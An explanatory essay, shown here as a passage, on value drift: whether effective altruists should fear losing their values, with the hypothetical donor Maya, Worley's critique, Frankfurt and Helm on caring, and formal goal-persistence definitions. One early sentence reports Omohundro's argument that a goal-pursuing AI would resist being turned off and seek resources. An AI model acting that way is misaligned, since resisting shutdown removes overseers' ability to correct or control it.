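# Value drift and learning: whether it makes sense to fear changing your mind about what matters

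## What value drift means and why people fear it

Value drift is a change in what a person values for its own sake that does not come from learning, though many writers use the phrase more loosely for any change of values. Effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can with their money and careers, discuss it most often because many of them fear that they will one day stop wanting to do good. Critics reply that someone who changes their mind after learning more has lost nothing, and that anyone who truly cares about a cause will keep choosing it until the circumstances change.

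Consider one donor, Maya. At 24 she gives a tenth of her income to charities that campaign for farmed animals. At 40 she gives them nothing. At least five different histories could lie between those two dates:

- (A) She learns that the charities do not work. They win promises from farms, and the farms carry on as before.
- (B) New evidence about nervous systems convinces her that the animals her charities protect cannot suffer.
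- (C) A philosophical argument persuades her that human welfare counts for far more than she had thought, and she moves her money to charities for people.
- (D) New friends, a mortgage and the passing of time wear the concern away. Nobody argues her out of it.
- (E) A head injury, or years of propaganda, removes it.

Telling these apart requires distinguishing final values from instrumental ones. A final value is something a person values for its own sake, while an instrumental value is something they value because it leads to something else. Reducing suffering was a final value for Maya at 24, and she valued her monthly donation instrumentally, as a way to do that.

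In A, only the means has failed. If someone shows Maya a charity that works, she will start giving again. In B, her final values can also stay the same, depending on how one describes them. If she cared about suffering, she has only learned that there is less of it in those barns than she believed. If she cared about hens whether or not they feel anything, the evidence gave her no reason to stop, so something else must have changed.

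In C, by contrast, the argument changes Maya's final values. She may still care about animals a little, but she now ranks human troubles so far above theirs that an animal charity never reaches the top of her list. How much weight a person gives one end against another is part of what they value for its own sake. D and E also change her final values, but without any argument.

You couldn't tell from Maya's bank statements which history was hers. Suppose she scores a charity by multiplying the chance that its beneficiaries can suffer by the weight she puts on their suffering. At 24 she puts the chance at 0.8 and the weight at 10 for the animal charity, which gives it a score of 8, while the best charity for people scores 5. In B the chance falls to 0.1, so the animal charity's score drops to 1. In C the chance stays at 0.8 but the weight falls to 1.25, which also gives a score of 1. Either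 way, she stops giving to the animal charity. This matters because most of what anyone knows about value drift comes from watching what people do.

### From artificial agents to altruists

The altruists took the phrase from writing about artificial intelligence, where people were worrying about goals before the phrase existed. Omohundro (2008) argued that, without special precautions, even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off and try to acquire resources. Its builders would not have to program this in, because the behaviour follows from pursuing goals. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, added that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. If that is right, a very intelligent agent whose final goals change has no particular tendency to adopt better ones.

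An early use of the term "value drift" appears in *Value Deathism* (Nesov, 2010), a short post on LessWrong, a discussion site for rationality and AI. Nesov described it as the "uncontrolled" evolution of value. The post was a reply to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who expected human values to keep changing as they always had, and the economist Robin Hanson, who thought it acceptable, if not ideal, for our descendants' values to differ from ours. Nesov compared them to people who talk themselves into thinking death is desirable because it seems unavoidable. Nesov argued that the likelihood of a loss doesn't determine how bad it is, and that a future shaped by agents with other values will be worse by the standards of our own values.

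Nesov also held that speed makes no moral difference. A gradual change is easier to excuse as business as usual, but the end result may be the same. In Maya's case, D and E illustrate this. Most people would find the head injury much more alarming than sixteen years of dinner parties and mortgage payments, even though the animals lose her donations either way.

Readers of Nesov's post objected at once, and two of their objections have lasted. One reader argued that present values are better than our ancestors' because we have better information. For example, our ancestors disapproved of lending money at interest, and would probably have changed their minds if they had seen what loans do in a modern economy. That example looks more like A than C, since the ancestors could have kept all their final values. Another reader expected their own values to change in response to future events, and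 said that they valued this now. Such a person would lose something they value if the future kept today's values fixed.

By 2018 effective altruists were applying the phrase "value drift" to their own lives. The concern was now a few decades of one person's giving rather than the whole future, and most people would call much of what they described a change of priorities. In *Empirical data on value drift*, Savoie (2018) looked back over acquaintances from five years in the movement and found that about half had cut back sharply. Many of them had once been very confident that they never would.

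Two weeks later Meissner (2018), in *Concrete ways to reduce risks of value drift and lifestyle drift*, explained why this should trouble an altruist. People can usually do the most good in mid-career, when they have skills and money. The chance that they stop therefore makes the good we should expect them to do over a lifetime less than the good they could do. In an invented example, Maya plans to give $3,000 a year for ten years and then $10,000 a year for twenty, a total of $230,000. If there is an even chance that she stops for good after the first ten years, the expected total falls to $130,000, and the whole difference comes from the years when she would have had the most to give.

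The fear also has a more personal side. Meissner wrote that losing this motivation would be "a small moral tragedy to my present self". The later self, having stopped caring, might not feel it as a tragedy at all.

### Which changes count

Writers who worry about value drift often disagree about what it is. *Is value drift net-positive, net-negative, or neither?* (Jurczyk, 2019), a question put to other effective altruists, contrasts the broadest definition, any change in values, with the narrowest, Savoie's, which is becoming less motivated to do altruistic things. Jurczyk thought the narrow kind of drift was almost certainly bad on balance but was unsure about the broad kind. This suggests that much of the disagreement about whether drift is bad comes from the choice of definition.

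The LessWrong entry on *Value Drift* defines the term broadly. It covers both people and AI systems, and for people it lists life experience and personal growth among the causes. C, D and E all fit this definition. Because the entry also includes changes in a person's beliefs, the definition could be stretched to fit A and B, but it would then cover nearly every way a person's mind can change between 24 and 40.

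Savoie, by contrast, deliberately excluded changes of cause, so someone who moved their donations from an AI research institute to a malaria charity had not drifted. By this definition C is not drift, which seems right. But the definition also has trouble with E. Propaganda might leave Maya as willing to make sacrifices as before, but for a worse cause, and a definition based only on how altruistic she is would not count that as drift.

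Meissner counted a loss of effectiveness as drift, as well as a loss of altruism, but exempted a switch to anything equally or more effective. That deals with the propaganda, but it means nobody can say whether C is drift until they have decided whether Maya's new charities do as much good as her old ones, which she and her younger self would disagree about. In the finished thesis, *Value drift in the effective altruism movement*, Jurczyk (2019) added that drift typically runs from altruistic values towards those that society expects of everyone. This describes D fairly, but leaves open whether the person had a good reason to change.

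In practice, people also use "value drift" to mean leaving the community. It is much easier to find out whether someone still turns up than what they value. Todd (2020) put the phrase in quotation marks in the title of *Review of 'value drift' estimates, and several new estimates*, and warned against comparing the figures side by side because the samples contain people with very different levels of engagement. The comments under Savoie's post show the shift from values to membership. Readers tried to work out how many of the 2011 team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, were still dedicated. One reader revised the tally because a team member no longer really identified with effective altruism, and another pointed out that a different member had since come back to a job at the centre, but neither fact settles what those two people cared about.

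Meissner saw the problem and allowed that a person could leave the community without drifting, as long as helping others effectively remained one of their top priorities. Someone can also drift without leaving, if they keep attending for the company long after they stopped caring about helping others.

### A change of values and a change of life

A person who stops giving may still have the same values. For example, a donor who takes a pay cut to work for a charity may have nothing left to donate. Meissner introduced the term "lifestyle drift" for changes in circumstances that make it harder to act on one's values, and kept "value drift" for changes in the values or motivation themselves.

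The distinction is a good one, but Meissner's examples of lifestyle drift are odd. They include buying a larger house, having a fancier wedding and travelling more often, all of which people choose, unlike illness or redundancy. Someone who buys the larger house instead of donating the money has weighed the two options, and if they would have weighed them differently ten years earlier, it is natural to suspect that their values have changed.

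A better test is to ask what would happen if the obstacle went away. Suppose Maya stops giving because of her mortgage, then at 40 inherits enough to pay it off. If she goes back to her old charities the next month, her values had stayed the same. If it never occurs to her to give again, this is case D, and the mortgage was one of the reasons she gradually stopped caring.

Real cases tend to mix changes in circumstances with changes in values. One reader of Meissner's post described leaving a non-profit job to train as a nurse practitioner. The new classmates mostly wanted to help people and live comfortably. The reader stopped asking how much difference one more clinician makes, because the question threatened everyone in the room. After a break-up, the reader began dating other professionals in an expensive city and thinking about spending more on appearance. Because of student debt, the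 reader would also have to give salary more weight in choosing a first job than they would have liked. The debt is plainly a circumstance, and the reader still wished things were otherwise. The new interest in appearance is harder to place. It began with what private practices expected people to wear, but by the end the reader was calling it a drift of values, and a person can make that shift without noticing when it happens.

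### Drift from what?

People usually measure drift from the moment when a person was most committed, but it is not obvious why they should choose that moment. A reader replying to Jurczyk's question remarked that everyone who joins effective altruism has drifted away from some other set of values. Maya may not have thought about farm animals at 18. If she began to care about them because of new friends at university, and not because of any argument or evidence, then she acquired her concern by much the same process that removes it in D. Few altruists would call the earlier change drift, and even fewer would wish that she had tried to prevent it.

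Another reader in the same thread defended the asymmetry, arguing that people with unusually good values should expect random changes to move them back towards the average, so drift among altruists will tend to be for the worse. The statistics are sound, but the argument applies only to random changes, and it assumes that the altruists' values are unusually good to begin with, which a person in case C has come to doubt.

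The movement can shift as well. Over its first decade or so, effective altruism moved much of its attention from global poverty to the long-term future and the prevention of catastrophes, and became more willing to fund long shots on thin evidence. Someone who joined to pay for malaria nets, because careful trials supported them, might leave ten years later. That person has drifted relative to the movement, even though they are one of the few whose values haven't changed since they joined.

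These problems come from defining drift by its direction or by the company a person keeps. They ease if we define drift by how the change came about. D and E are then drift, because nothing in them bears on whether animals deserve Maya's concern. C is learning, provided that the argument was good and was what actually changed her mind. A drawback of this definition is that it also counts some changes for the better as drift, perhaps including Maya's conversion at university.

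The proviso about C is serious. In the same thread, a commenter called Larks distinguished changes that a person's current values would endorse, such as thinking hard about two conflicting values and prioritizing one, from changes caused by a blow to the head, propaganda, or the half-conscious discovery that some opinion carries high status. Larks thought endorsed changes were rare, and suspected that most changes that seem endorsed really come from propaganda or status. Yet even people who fear drift usually want to leave room for endorsed changes. Meissner suggested writing a letter to one's future self listing the value changes one would accept, such as those that come from knowing more moral philosophy.

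Others think the fear is entirely misplaced, and Gordon Worley has argued that it is confused. Does a change that comes through learning count as drift at all? And is Maya, at 24, wrong to fear what she will care about at 40?

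## The argument that the fear is confused

Gordon Worley argued against fearing value drift in "Let Values Drift", posted on LessWrong in June 2019, and again in a comment on Toon Alfrink's Effective Altruism Forum post "Against value drift". In the comment, he wrote that people who worry about drift seem to fear that they might learn more, decide they had been wrong and want something different, which he thought would be good. Others say that their lives will change and pull them away from altruism. Worley called this clinging to the present. He replied that "if you truly, deeply care about altruism, you'll keep picking it in every moment", until the world has changed so much that you stop.

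Taken together, the post and the comment give roughly this argument:

- A person's values are patterns in what they judge to be good, and not things they possess.
- These patterns respond to the conditions the person lives in.
- When someone's values change, then, either they have learned something or the world has changed.
- It is good to change in response to new information.
- Someone who truly cares about a cause will keep choosing it until the world changes enough.
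- The fear of drift is therefore attachment to the values one happens to have now.

Worley didn't lay out the steps this way, and he told his readers that he was "a little bit lost" in parts of his reasoning. We can test the other steps without settling the large question of what caring commits a person to.

### Values as habits of judgement

Worley begins with the metaphor of drift, which suggests that values are objects floating from one place to another. Saying that Maya "has" altruism as a value also makes it sound like something she owns. Worley thinks all we will actually find is a person repeatedly judging things to be good, bad or neutral.

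Worley borrows a model from control theory, the study of systems such as thermostats, which measure something, compare it with a target and correct the difference. On this model, the brain consists of many such systems stacked in layers, and judging something good is a signal that things are moving towards a target. When Maya gives money and her brain registers this as good, the signal makes her more likely to do something similar again. After enough repetitions, Maya or anyone watching her can describe the pattern by saying that she values altruism. Worley doesn't address why her brain registered giving as good to begin with.

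On this view a value can't drift by itself. Maya's judgements change one at a time, and the value that summarises them changes afterwards. Worley compares talk of drifting values to saying that the continents drawn on our maps drift over geological time. But the continents themselves do move, as Maya's judgements do. Someone who fears that Maya will stop caring can express the whole fear in Worley's terms, as a fear that she judges it good to help hens at 24 and will no longer make that judgement at 40.

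One commenter on LessWrong objected that this kind of reasoning would eliminate every abstract property, not only values. Worley replied that abstract properties do exist, in the sense that an observer can pick them out, but that some correspond to the physical world more neatly than others. Colour corresponds well because it tracks the behaviour of light, while the ideas in a book correspond poorly because they need a reader. Worley thereby concedes most of the objection, because if Maya's concern for animals is as real as the ideas in a book, it is real enough for her to lose.

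Worley also claimed, more ambitiously, that nobody can look at a change of values from the outside, because our own judgements have already shaped how we see it by the time we put the question into words. The LessWrong entry on *Value Drift* describes values as changing "often in ways that weren't originally intended". This wording makes the original intentions the standard, and Worley asks why the earlier judgement should take priority over the later one.

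### Every value has a cause

Worley wrote that altruists are altruists because conditions in their lives led them to be, "and if those conditions change so be it". This drew the longest and angriest reply on LessWrong. The critic pointed out that every value has a cause of this kind, so having one doesn't distinguish the values worth keeping from the rest. To get from "this value has a cause" to "let it go", Worley would also have to assume that a value isn't worth protecting if events could have given the person a different one. This could have happened with any value, so the assumption implies that none are worth protecting. The critic added that the assumption is itself an unappealing value judgement.

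Suppose Maya cares about hens because a friend at university took her to see a farm. If the friend had been ill that day, she might never have thought about them. But her horror of cruelty to children also comes from how her parents raised her, and hardly anyone would tell her not to worry about losing that.

Worley replied that he hadn't meant to tell anyone what to do. He just found it strange to oppose drift, and attachment was the best explanation he could find. He added that he wouldn't consider any value worth preserving against drift, which is roughly what the critic had concluded from his argument. He reasoned that values adapt and last if they stay useful in a person's circumstances, and he found it odd to hold on to one that is no longer useful.

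Whether adopting a useful value counts as learning depends largely on what the value is supposed to be useful for. Someone who moves to a town where everybody despises a minority may find it useful to despise them too, but it would be strange to call this adaptation learning.

This exposes a tension between Worley's two pieces. In the forum comment, he defends changes of value because people may discover they were wrong. In the LessWrong discussion, he allows no standard for values beyond what people judge good at the time and what suits their circumstances. If Maya can find out by some further standard that she was wrong at 24, she can also use it to condemn some of the changes that might happen to her by 40. If there is no such standard, no change in her values can be an improvement, and it is hard to see why updating them would be good.

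Worley also asked the critic how anyone can judge which values are better except by using the values they already have. He didn't conclude that no value is better than any other, since people can't help preferring some to others. But he thought only a bias toward the present could make us favour our current values over the ones we would hold in different circumstances.

The philosopher Agnes Callard describes the same predicament in a conversation with Robin Hanson, *Can We Change Values?*, on the podcast Minds Almost Meeting. Callard says a person can criticise one value from the standpoint of another that they hold fixed. For example, someone who loves buying dresses may also want space left in the bedroom. Even a person who doubts their values because they might be wrong must value being right. This point supports Worley's critic at least as much as Worley. If every assessment has to start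 from some values, Maya is not showing a special bias when she starts from her own, since she has no others.

The critic readily accepted this. They would agree that evolution could have produced creatures without sympathy and would keep the same values anyway, much as the winner of a race doesn't agonise over races someone else might have won. Another commenter thought that an argument for a value is not circular if the reason for accepting it differs from the value it recommends, and that most arguments assume only that people should be rational. This reply would require values to be something we can learn about, which is a larger dispute.

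A later reader pointed out that the advice to let conditions take their course overlooks something: our attempts to control how our values drift are part of how they drift. People make the same mistake when they think arguing is pointless because the future is already determined, since the arguing is part of what changes the other person's mind. If Maya makes a point of staying in touch with the friends who took her to that farm, those friendships are as much a condition of her life as her mortgage is. She can accept that conditions shape her values and still have no reason to let the mortgage alone shape them.

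### Getting used to inequality

Hardly anyone in either thread denied that it is good to change in response to new information. The disagreement was over whether values usually change that way.

Under Worley's forum comment, a reader wrote that they worried living in the San Francisco Bay Area was making them care less about extreme differences in wealth. They saw such differences so regularly that they no longer felt the frustration they once had. This felt like getting used to something rather than a considered change of belief, and they thought "value drift" described it well. They could try to stop using their emotions as a guide to what they valued, but emotions are a useful shortcut and ignoring them takes effort.

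Worley answered that the reader probably still had the same values but, because conditions had changed, was expressing them in ways they would not have endorsed beforehand. He argued that the reader wouldn't be worried if their values had really changed.

This is partly right, since a person who has completely stopped caring about inequality is unlikely to worry about having stopped. But the fear of drift is about the future, and the person who feels it still has the values. Someone who worries about going blind can usually still see, and their sight doesn't prove that they have nothing to worry about. If Worley's test were the right one, nobody could ever worry about drift at the right time, because the worry would show that the change hadn't happened and would be gone once it had.

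The test also fails for partial changes. Suppose that, in the earlier scoring example, the weight Maya puts on animal suffering has slipped from 10 to 7, though she has learned nothing that would justify it. With the chance of suffering still at 0.8, the animal charity scores 5.6 against 5 for the best charity for people, so she keeps giving to it. If the weight slips to 6, the score will fall to 4.8 and she will move her money. Her values have already changed, but she still cares enough about animals to be troubled by the trend. The Bay Area reader seems to have been in much the same position.

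Worley could reply that the world has changed in all these cases, as his argument allows. But "the world" is ambiguous. If it means the facts that bear on whether animals deserve Maya's help, such as what happens in the barns and what hens can feel, then it is false that every change of values reflects either new information or a changed world. In case D, her concern wears away although none of those facts have changed and she has learned nothing about them. If "the world" includes everything around Maya and inside her head, the claim is true but no comfort, because it covers the head injury in case E as easily as it covers a good argument. The claim about what a person who truly cares will do also depends on what "the world" means.

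The Bay Area reader then asked whether they would still value the welfare of distant people as much if they felt that they valued it but stopped donating to help them. Worley replied that the reader seemed to identify with their values, as if they would no longer be themselves with different ones, and that this confused matters. He doubted he could persuade them otherwise in a short comment.

Some people identify with their values in this way. One forum writer, annoyed by how loosely altruists used the term "value drift", described having one's values changed as a kind of tiny death. A commenter disagreed, saying the usual case is more like someone who means to go to the gym but takes a phone call, goes to work and ends up on the sofa, and who is still the person who wanted to go. But the reader's question to Worley doesn't depend on who is right. Even if Maya doesn't care whether she remains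 the same person, she can still notice that the animals get less help if she stops giving.

Worley himself thought one version of the fear made sense. In his comment, he suggested that people should worry about the world "listing", meaning that it stops filling up with the things they want and starts to change at random. He thought worrying about value drift was a short-sighted way of noticing this. Yet Maya's future donations are part of how the world will go. If she expects to do good for several decades and then finds that she may stop after one decade, she has found one way the world could list, and she has an unusual amount of control over it.

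### Attachment and idealised values

Another objection on LessWrong was that Worley had misunderstood what people are afraid of losing. They want to protect their idealised values, which are what they would value after full information and careful reflection, rather than their current opinions. If a new moral argument changes someone's mind and brings their opinions closer to those idealised values, then nothing has drifted and they are better off by their own standards. The commenter distinguished this from a cosmic ray altering someone's brain, and was content to let altruists "drift" in the first sense. In Maya's case, this would mean welcoming C, if the argument was a good one, and fearing D and E.

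Worley answered that if the idea of a value is confused, the idea of an idealised value must be at least as confused, since it is even further from anything that happens in a brain. He suspected that we construct idealised values as we reason and that they correspond to nothing clear in the world, and he was nervous about using them to justify any policy.

The worry about policy is fair, because nobody can inspect Maya's idealised values, and her old friends could insist that she still cares about hens "deep down" whatever she told them. But Worley relied on a similar idea. His first reason for thinking well of value drift was that it reflects new evidence and more time to reach reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person has adjusted their principles and their particular judgements until they fit together. That is close to what the commenter meant by idealised values. If the notion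 is too confused to support the fear of drift, it is also too confused to support the claim that drift is usually an improvement.

Worley's conclusion that the fear comes from attachment to present values is partly a psychological claim. It implies that someone who was simply attached to their present values should dread being argued out of them as much as losing them to a mortgage. Yet the Bay Area reader had no objection to learning more and valuing different things, and the commenter who raised idealised values thought that good arguments should be allowed to change people's values. These are only statements made in advance, and someone can sincerely promise to welcome a good argument and then find reasons not to read it. Still, the people in these threads distinguished between the two kinds of change, which attachment alone would not lead us to expect.

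Even if the fear comes from attachment, it could be reasonable. Evolution probably gave us our fear of heights, and heights are still dangerous. The critic's point about values applies to fears too. We can't tell whether a fear is justified just by finding out what caused it.

Some readers were more sympathetic to Worley. One said that if their values had stayed fixed from the age of six, other people would think they were mentally ill. They would worry about someone who adopted a new ideology every day, and also about someone who kept the "correct" one from age 12 to 80. The reader saw how fast values should change, and in which direction, as a judgement that people bring to the question. Another reader, on the forum, agreed with Worley that people who change their views through research or introspection can look like victims of drift to those who still hold the old views.

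Worley later wrote that he had become less confused about values. He still thought something in the worry about drift was unnecessary, and believed he could now argue this better, but he had other projects.

### If racists did the same

Worley advised letting altruists drift, and some of his reasons don't depend on his theory of values. One is that most people can't stay firm when their circumstances change, which protects them from committing too heavily before they know what they are doing. That is a sensible thing to say to a 24-year-old, but a mortgage can weaken a wise commitment as easily as a foolish one. The fading of Maya's concern is therefore very weak evidence about whether she was right to have it.

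He also thought that effective altruism would probably gain a new member for each one it lost, with most of the turnover among the least committed. This may reassure an organisation that needs to keep its numbers up, but it is less reassuring for anyone who cares about the results. A group of 100 that loses ten people and recruits ten others would have had 110 members if the first ten had stayed, unless their leaving made room for the recruits. Commitment is also hard to judge beforehand, as Savoie's once-confident acquaintances showed.

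Worley's most interesting argument compares altruists with racists. If we found out that a group of racists was arranging incentives to keep its members racist despite evidence that they should change, we would be troubled. Worley argued that we should therefore also be troubled when altruists arrange incentives to keep one another altruistic despite contrary evidence, because this disregards people's wish to decide for themselves what to believe and how to act.

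An obvious reply is that racism is bad and altruism is good. The commenter kbog took this view in *Is value drift net-positive, net-negative, or neither?*, welcoming drift among people with bad values and regretting it among people with good ones. Another commenter, Mati Roy, objected that it is confused to call values better or worse, because things are good or bad only according to some set of values. Worley's comparison has a similar purpose. Racists also believe their values are good, so a rule that lets people protect good values will in practice let everyone protect whatever values they have.

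A woman who has left a racist gang and knows she could slide back might move to another city, stop answering her old friends and spend her weekends with people who would be appalled by them. She would be protecting her present values from drift, and hardly anyone would find this troubling. So protecting one's values can't in itself be what bothers us about the racists.

Besides the racism, that leaves the phrase "in the face of evidence". The gang in Worley's example keeps its members from responding to reasons, which would be wrong of altruists too. If Maya's friends hid from her the philosophical argument that changes her mind in C, or made her ashamed to discuss it, they would be treating her as the racists treat their members. They would not be hiding anything from her if they invited her to dinner once a month to keep her concern from fading as it does in D.

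Groups often do both at once. A group of altruists can discourage awkward questions as effectively as the nursing student's classmates did, especially from someone who has started to doubt the cause and has most of their friends in it. The monthly dinner that sustains Maya's concern may also be why she never says she has changed her mind. Worley's comparison is a good warning about this, but it doesn't justify letting all values drift.

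### Whether incentives explain the change

Alfrink's "Against value drift", the post under which Worley commented, gives another reason to think the term is a mistake. Alfrink argued that people act from selfish motives, such as power, survival, prestige and the chance of having children, and that it is wrong to say they also have altruistic values. On this view, people behave altruistically as long as it serves those motives, and when they stop, it is their incentives that have drifted, not their values.

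For example, Maya's friends at 24 might have admired her for giving away a tenth of her income, while her friends at 40 admire a well-chosen kitchen. On Alfrink's account, she wanted admiration all along. If so, D never involved a change in her final values, because concern for animals was never one of them. Alfrink's view goes further than Worley's, which allowed that altruism could be a real pattern in what someone judges good.

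A commenter called technicalities replied with people who had defied the incentives around them: Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who told his colleagues that they were infecting their patients; Irena Sendler, who smuggled Jewish children out of the Warsaw ghetto; and Sophie Scholl, a student who distributed leaflets against the Nazis. The challenge excluded religious martyrs because the hope of heaven is an incentive. Scholl's case is especially hard to reconcile with Alfrink's view. Kauppinen recounts in *Dying for a Cause* that the Gestapo arrested her at the University of Munich in February 1943 and, because she was a young woman, offered her the chance to save herself by recanting, which she refused.

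One reader defended a milder version of Alfrink's view, that these people mainly wanted to do good but must also have hoped for recognition one day, or for the approval of one or two people close to them. But we can make up a hidden preference like this for anything a person does. Technicalities asked what we gain by it when there is a simpler explanation, that these people cared about something besides their own wellbeing. It is also odd to explain an act by social incentives when the strongest incentive, the death penalty, was against it. Another reader asked what evidence would persuade Alfrink to give up the idea that people always act selfishly. It is difficult to think of any if Scholl's refusal doesn't count against it.

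But very few altruists have been tested as Scholl was, so Alfrink could be right about most people who leave effective altruism even if he is wrong about her. One forum reader found it plausible that changing incentives explain much of the drift, but doubted that the incentives were so selfish. People might leave for their families, for something they find more interesting, or because they are bored.

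The little evidence available is mixed. Jurczyk interviewed 18 members of the movement, most of whom reported no significant drift. Those who did often attributed it to losing connection with the community, competing values or burnout. Losing connection with the community fits Alfrink's account well, since people then lose its approval too. Burnout also fits, if it means that altruism has become more draining than rewarding. Competing values fit less well, because they suggest that people were weighing one thing they cared about against another. The interviews can't establish how common each reason is, because there were so few and people were explaining their own behaviour.

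Some readers cared more about how the two terms would affect people's behaviour. One thought that "incentive drift" took agency away from individuals, and wanted to keep "value drift" for individuals because it would encourage them to take precautions. "Incentive drift" could then describe what the community does to its members, such as giving them too little praise. Another reader listed incentives the movement already had, such as cash prizes for forum posts and the reputation that comes with a job at one of its organisations. This reader thought the movement should admit that these were selfish incentives and design them to serve its goals.

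None of this makes the fear confused. If Maya finds out at 24 that her giving depends on her friends' admiration, she has more reason to worry about who her friends will be at 40, and a better idea of what to do about it. Incentives and values are also less separate than Alfrink's argument requires. In Worley's model, people come to value something because their brains keep registering it as good. If praise is part of what makes giving feel good to Maya, then years without praise will weaken her habit of judging it to be good, as well as the giving itself. If the praise returned after one year, she might start giving again at once, but after sixteen years it might no longer be enough.

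## What caring about something commits a person to

Worley claimed that people who truly care about altruism will keep choosing it until the world has changed enough. This could be a prediction about how such people will behave, a definition of truly caring, or a standard they ought to meet.

As a prediction, it has many apparent exceptions, including acquaintances of Savoie's who were once confident but later cut back. Some of them may have been fooling themselves from the start. But the prediction holds only if this is true of everyone who stopped without a good reason, and often our only evidence for that would be that they stopped.

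Temptation doesn't explain all of these cases either. Paul and Morton (2016) point out in *Grit* that wanting to avoid something unpleasant may explain why a person skips a day of writing, but often doesn't explain why they abandon a long-term goal. A doctoral student may see more of the field and come to a settled view that the degree is worth less than they had thought, even if the degree itself hasn't changed.

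Worley could say that circumstances changed in these cases too, and Maya did take on a mortgage. But "circumstances" is as ambiguous as "the world" was. If the claim is about the circumstances of her goal, such as what hens can feel, case D is a counterexample. If it also covers her own circumstances, such as her debts, it implies only that Maya will keep giving until something makes her stop.

If Maya stops in D, she may still have truly cared before. Suppose she gave away a tenth of her income for ten years before her concern faded. It would be odd to conclude that she hadn't cared during those years, when she did everything that a person who cares would do. The bolder claim, that stopping shows she never truly cared, is more plausible when the concern was brief. If a friend announces a passion for penguins on Friday and has forgotten it by Monday, we doubt that it was ever much of a passion.

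This definition also offers no reassurance. Suppose 100 donors give the same amount to help animals at 24 and feel the same way about it, but half will have stopped by 40. The definition implies that 50 of them truly care and are certain to continue. But none of them can tell which half they are in, so each should still expect an even chance of stopping. Animals still lose the support of 50 donors, and all the donors now also have to worry that they may not care even now.

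The third possibility is that someone who cares about a cause ought to keep choosing it as long as the circumstances surrounding the goal stay the same. This is the most interesting reading, but it gives Maya more reason to fear drift, because people often fail to do what they ought to do.

It is also unclear where such a requirement would come from. If the suffering of hens is bad enough, perhaps Maya ought to help them at 40, but so ought her neighbour, who has never thought about hens. The requirement could come from Maya's caring only if caring already involves some commitment to continue.

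### Wanting to go on wanting

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that when we care about something, we want to go on wanting it, at least until we have reached the goal. His Tanner Lectures, *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right* (2004), give the example of an idle wish to flick away a crumb. A person may be quite willing to act on this wish, but they don't care about flicking the crumb, because it would be all the same to them if the wish disappeared. When we do care about something, we feel that neglecting the desire is a lapse, and we are disposed to refresh it if it starts to fade.

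Frankfurt drew a similar contrast between desiring and caring in earlier work. He held that a desire has "no inherent persistence" and may exist only for a moment, while someone who cares about a thing necessarily thinks of themselves as having a future (Rousse 2016, *Care, Death, and Time in Heidegger and Frankfurt*).

On this account, caring about something includes some concern about drift. If Maya at 24 didn't mind at all whether her concern for hens lasted until spring, she would be treating it like the wish to flick the crumb. Worley saw the fear of drift as clinging to the present, but if Frankfurt is right, a little of that clinging distinguishes caring from an idle wish.

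Frankfurt's account of caring requires only a disposition to do something if the desire fades, and a person can have that disposition without ever worrying that the desire will fade. Most parents would be appalled to find themselves losing interest in their children, but they don't worry that it will happen.

The words "at least until we have reached the goal" matter more for some goals than for others. Rousse borrows an example from the Heidegger scholar William Blattner, who points out that an academic can get tenure and leave that goal behind, but nobody completes the task of being a teacher. Maya can stop wanting her country to ban battery cages once the ban is in force. But if she wants animals to suffer less, she may never finish, so her commitment to that desire has no set end.

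Frankfurt didn't think this commitment guarantees that the desire will last. He said that even within one person's life "love comes and it goes", and he regarded love as a kind of caring that we can't start or stop just by deciding to. To keep his discussion simple, he assumed that lovers never waver. He argued that such a wholehearted lover cannot deliberately try to stop loving, and that if they could, either something had already undermined their love or it had never been wholehearted.

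Frankfurt's argument concerns people who try to stop caring, and it allows that they may once have loved wholeheartedly. It is much narrower than the similar-sounding view that anyone who stops never truly cared. Maya in D never tries to stop. She takes out a mortgage because she wants a house, and her concern for hens wears away as a side effect. The argument doesn't imply that she was less than wholehearted at 24.

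Maya's wish to keep caring about animals may also give her little protection, because that wish can fade too. Suppose that each New Year she rates how much she cares and how much she would like to care, and that she visits a farm to refresh her concern whenever the second rating is at least 2 points higher than the first. Both start at 10. If only her concern falls, by half a point a year, she will visit a farm after four years. If both ratings fall at that rate, she will never visit one, and after sixteen years her concern will have dropped to 2. New friends who take no interest in hens are likely to lower both ratings, since they give her no reason to care or to wish that she cared more.

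In *Freedom of the Heart*, Helm doubts that this kind of wish is what makes someone care. He is responding to an earlier version of Frankfurt's account, which holds that a person cares about something if they wholeheartedly endorse their desire for it. Helm replies that someone may want to be moved to help the victims of a distant famine, and have no conflicting desire, but still not care about them. A parent rejected by their child, on the other hand, may go on caring while wishing they cared less.

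The rejected parent is a problem for the later account too, since they may not want their desire to continue. Frankfurt could answer that people are often so conflicted that we can say only that part of them loves something and part does not. But the parent doesn't seem to love the child any less for wishing the love would stop hurting. If so, concern about drift is common in caring but not essential to it.

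Helm proposes instead that caring about something means having a consistent pattern of emotions and desires concerning it. Someone who cares about a goal will normally be afraid when something threatens it, hopeful when it seems within reach and angry with people who get in the way. On Helm's view, the frustration that the Bay Area reader lost was part of caring about inequality, so the reader now cared less about it, although Worley thought the reader's values were probably intact.

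Helm also shows how hard it can be to revive a weakened concern. He describes Martin, an executive who realizes that his devotion to work is hurting his family. Martin resolves to care more about what his wife and children are doing, but spending time with them still feels like a chore. He has to make himself act like an interested father for a long time before he becomes one, if he ever does. If Maya notices the change at 40, she may be in a similar position with hens.

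Refreshing a concern also has risks. *The Moral. The Personal, and the Importance of What We Care About* (2001) criticises Frankfurt's principle that whatever a person cares about is important to them. It argues that caring can blind people to what is really important to them and reinforce their false belief that the thing they care about is what is important. If Maya visits a farm every time her concern weakens, she may never find out whether it weakened for a good reason.

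### When an agent may drop a goal

Researchers in artificial intelligence have tried to specify how committed an agent should be to its goals. A robot that dropped its goals at whim would never finish anything, but it must be able to drop some goals, or it would keep looking for a key it had already found. *Intention is choice with commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) sets out conditions under which an agent can drop a goal, meant as a specification for artificial agents and an approximate theory of human action.

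Their central notion is the "persistent goal". In the version that Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, give, an agent *x* has a persistent goal that *p* if:

- *x* has chosen that *p* will be true later;
- *x* believes that *p* is not true now; and
- before *x* stops choosing *p*, *x* will come to believe either that *p* is true or that *p* will never be true.

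In symbols, the last condition is BEFORE(BEL(*x*, *p*) ∨ BEL(*x*, □¬*p*), ¬CHOOSE(*x*, LATER *p*)), where BEL means "believes", ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not" and □ means "always".

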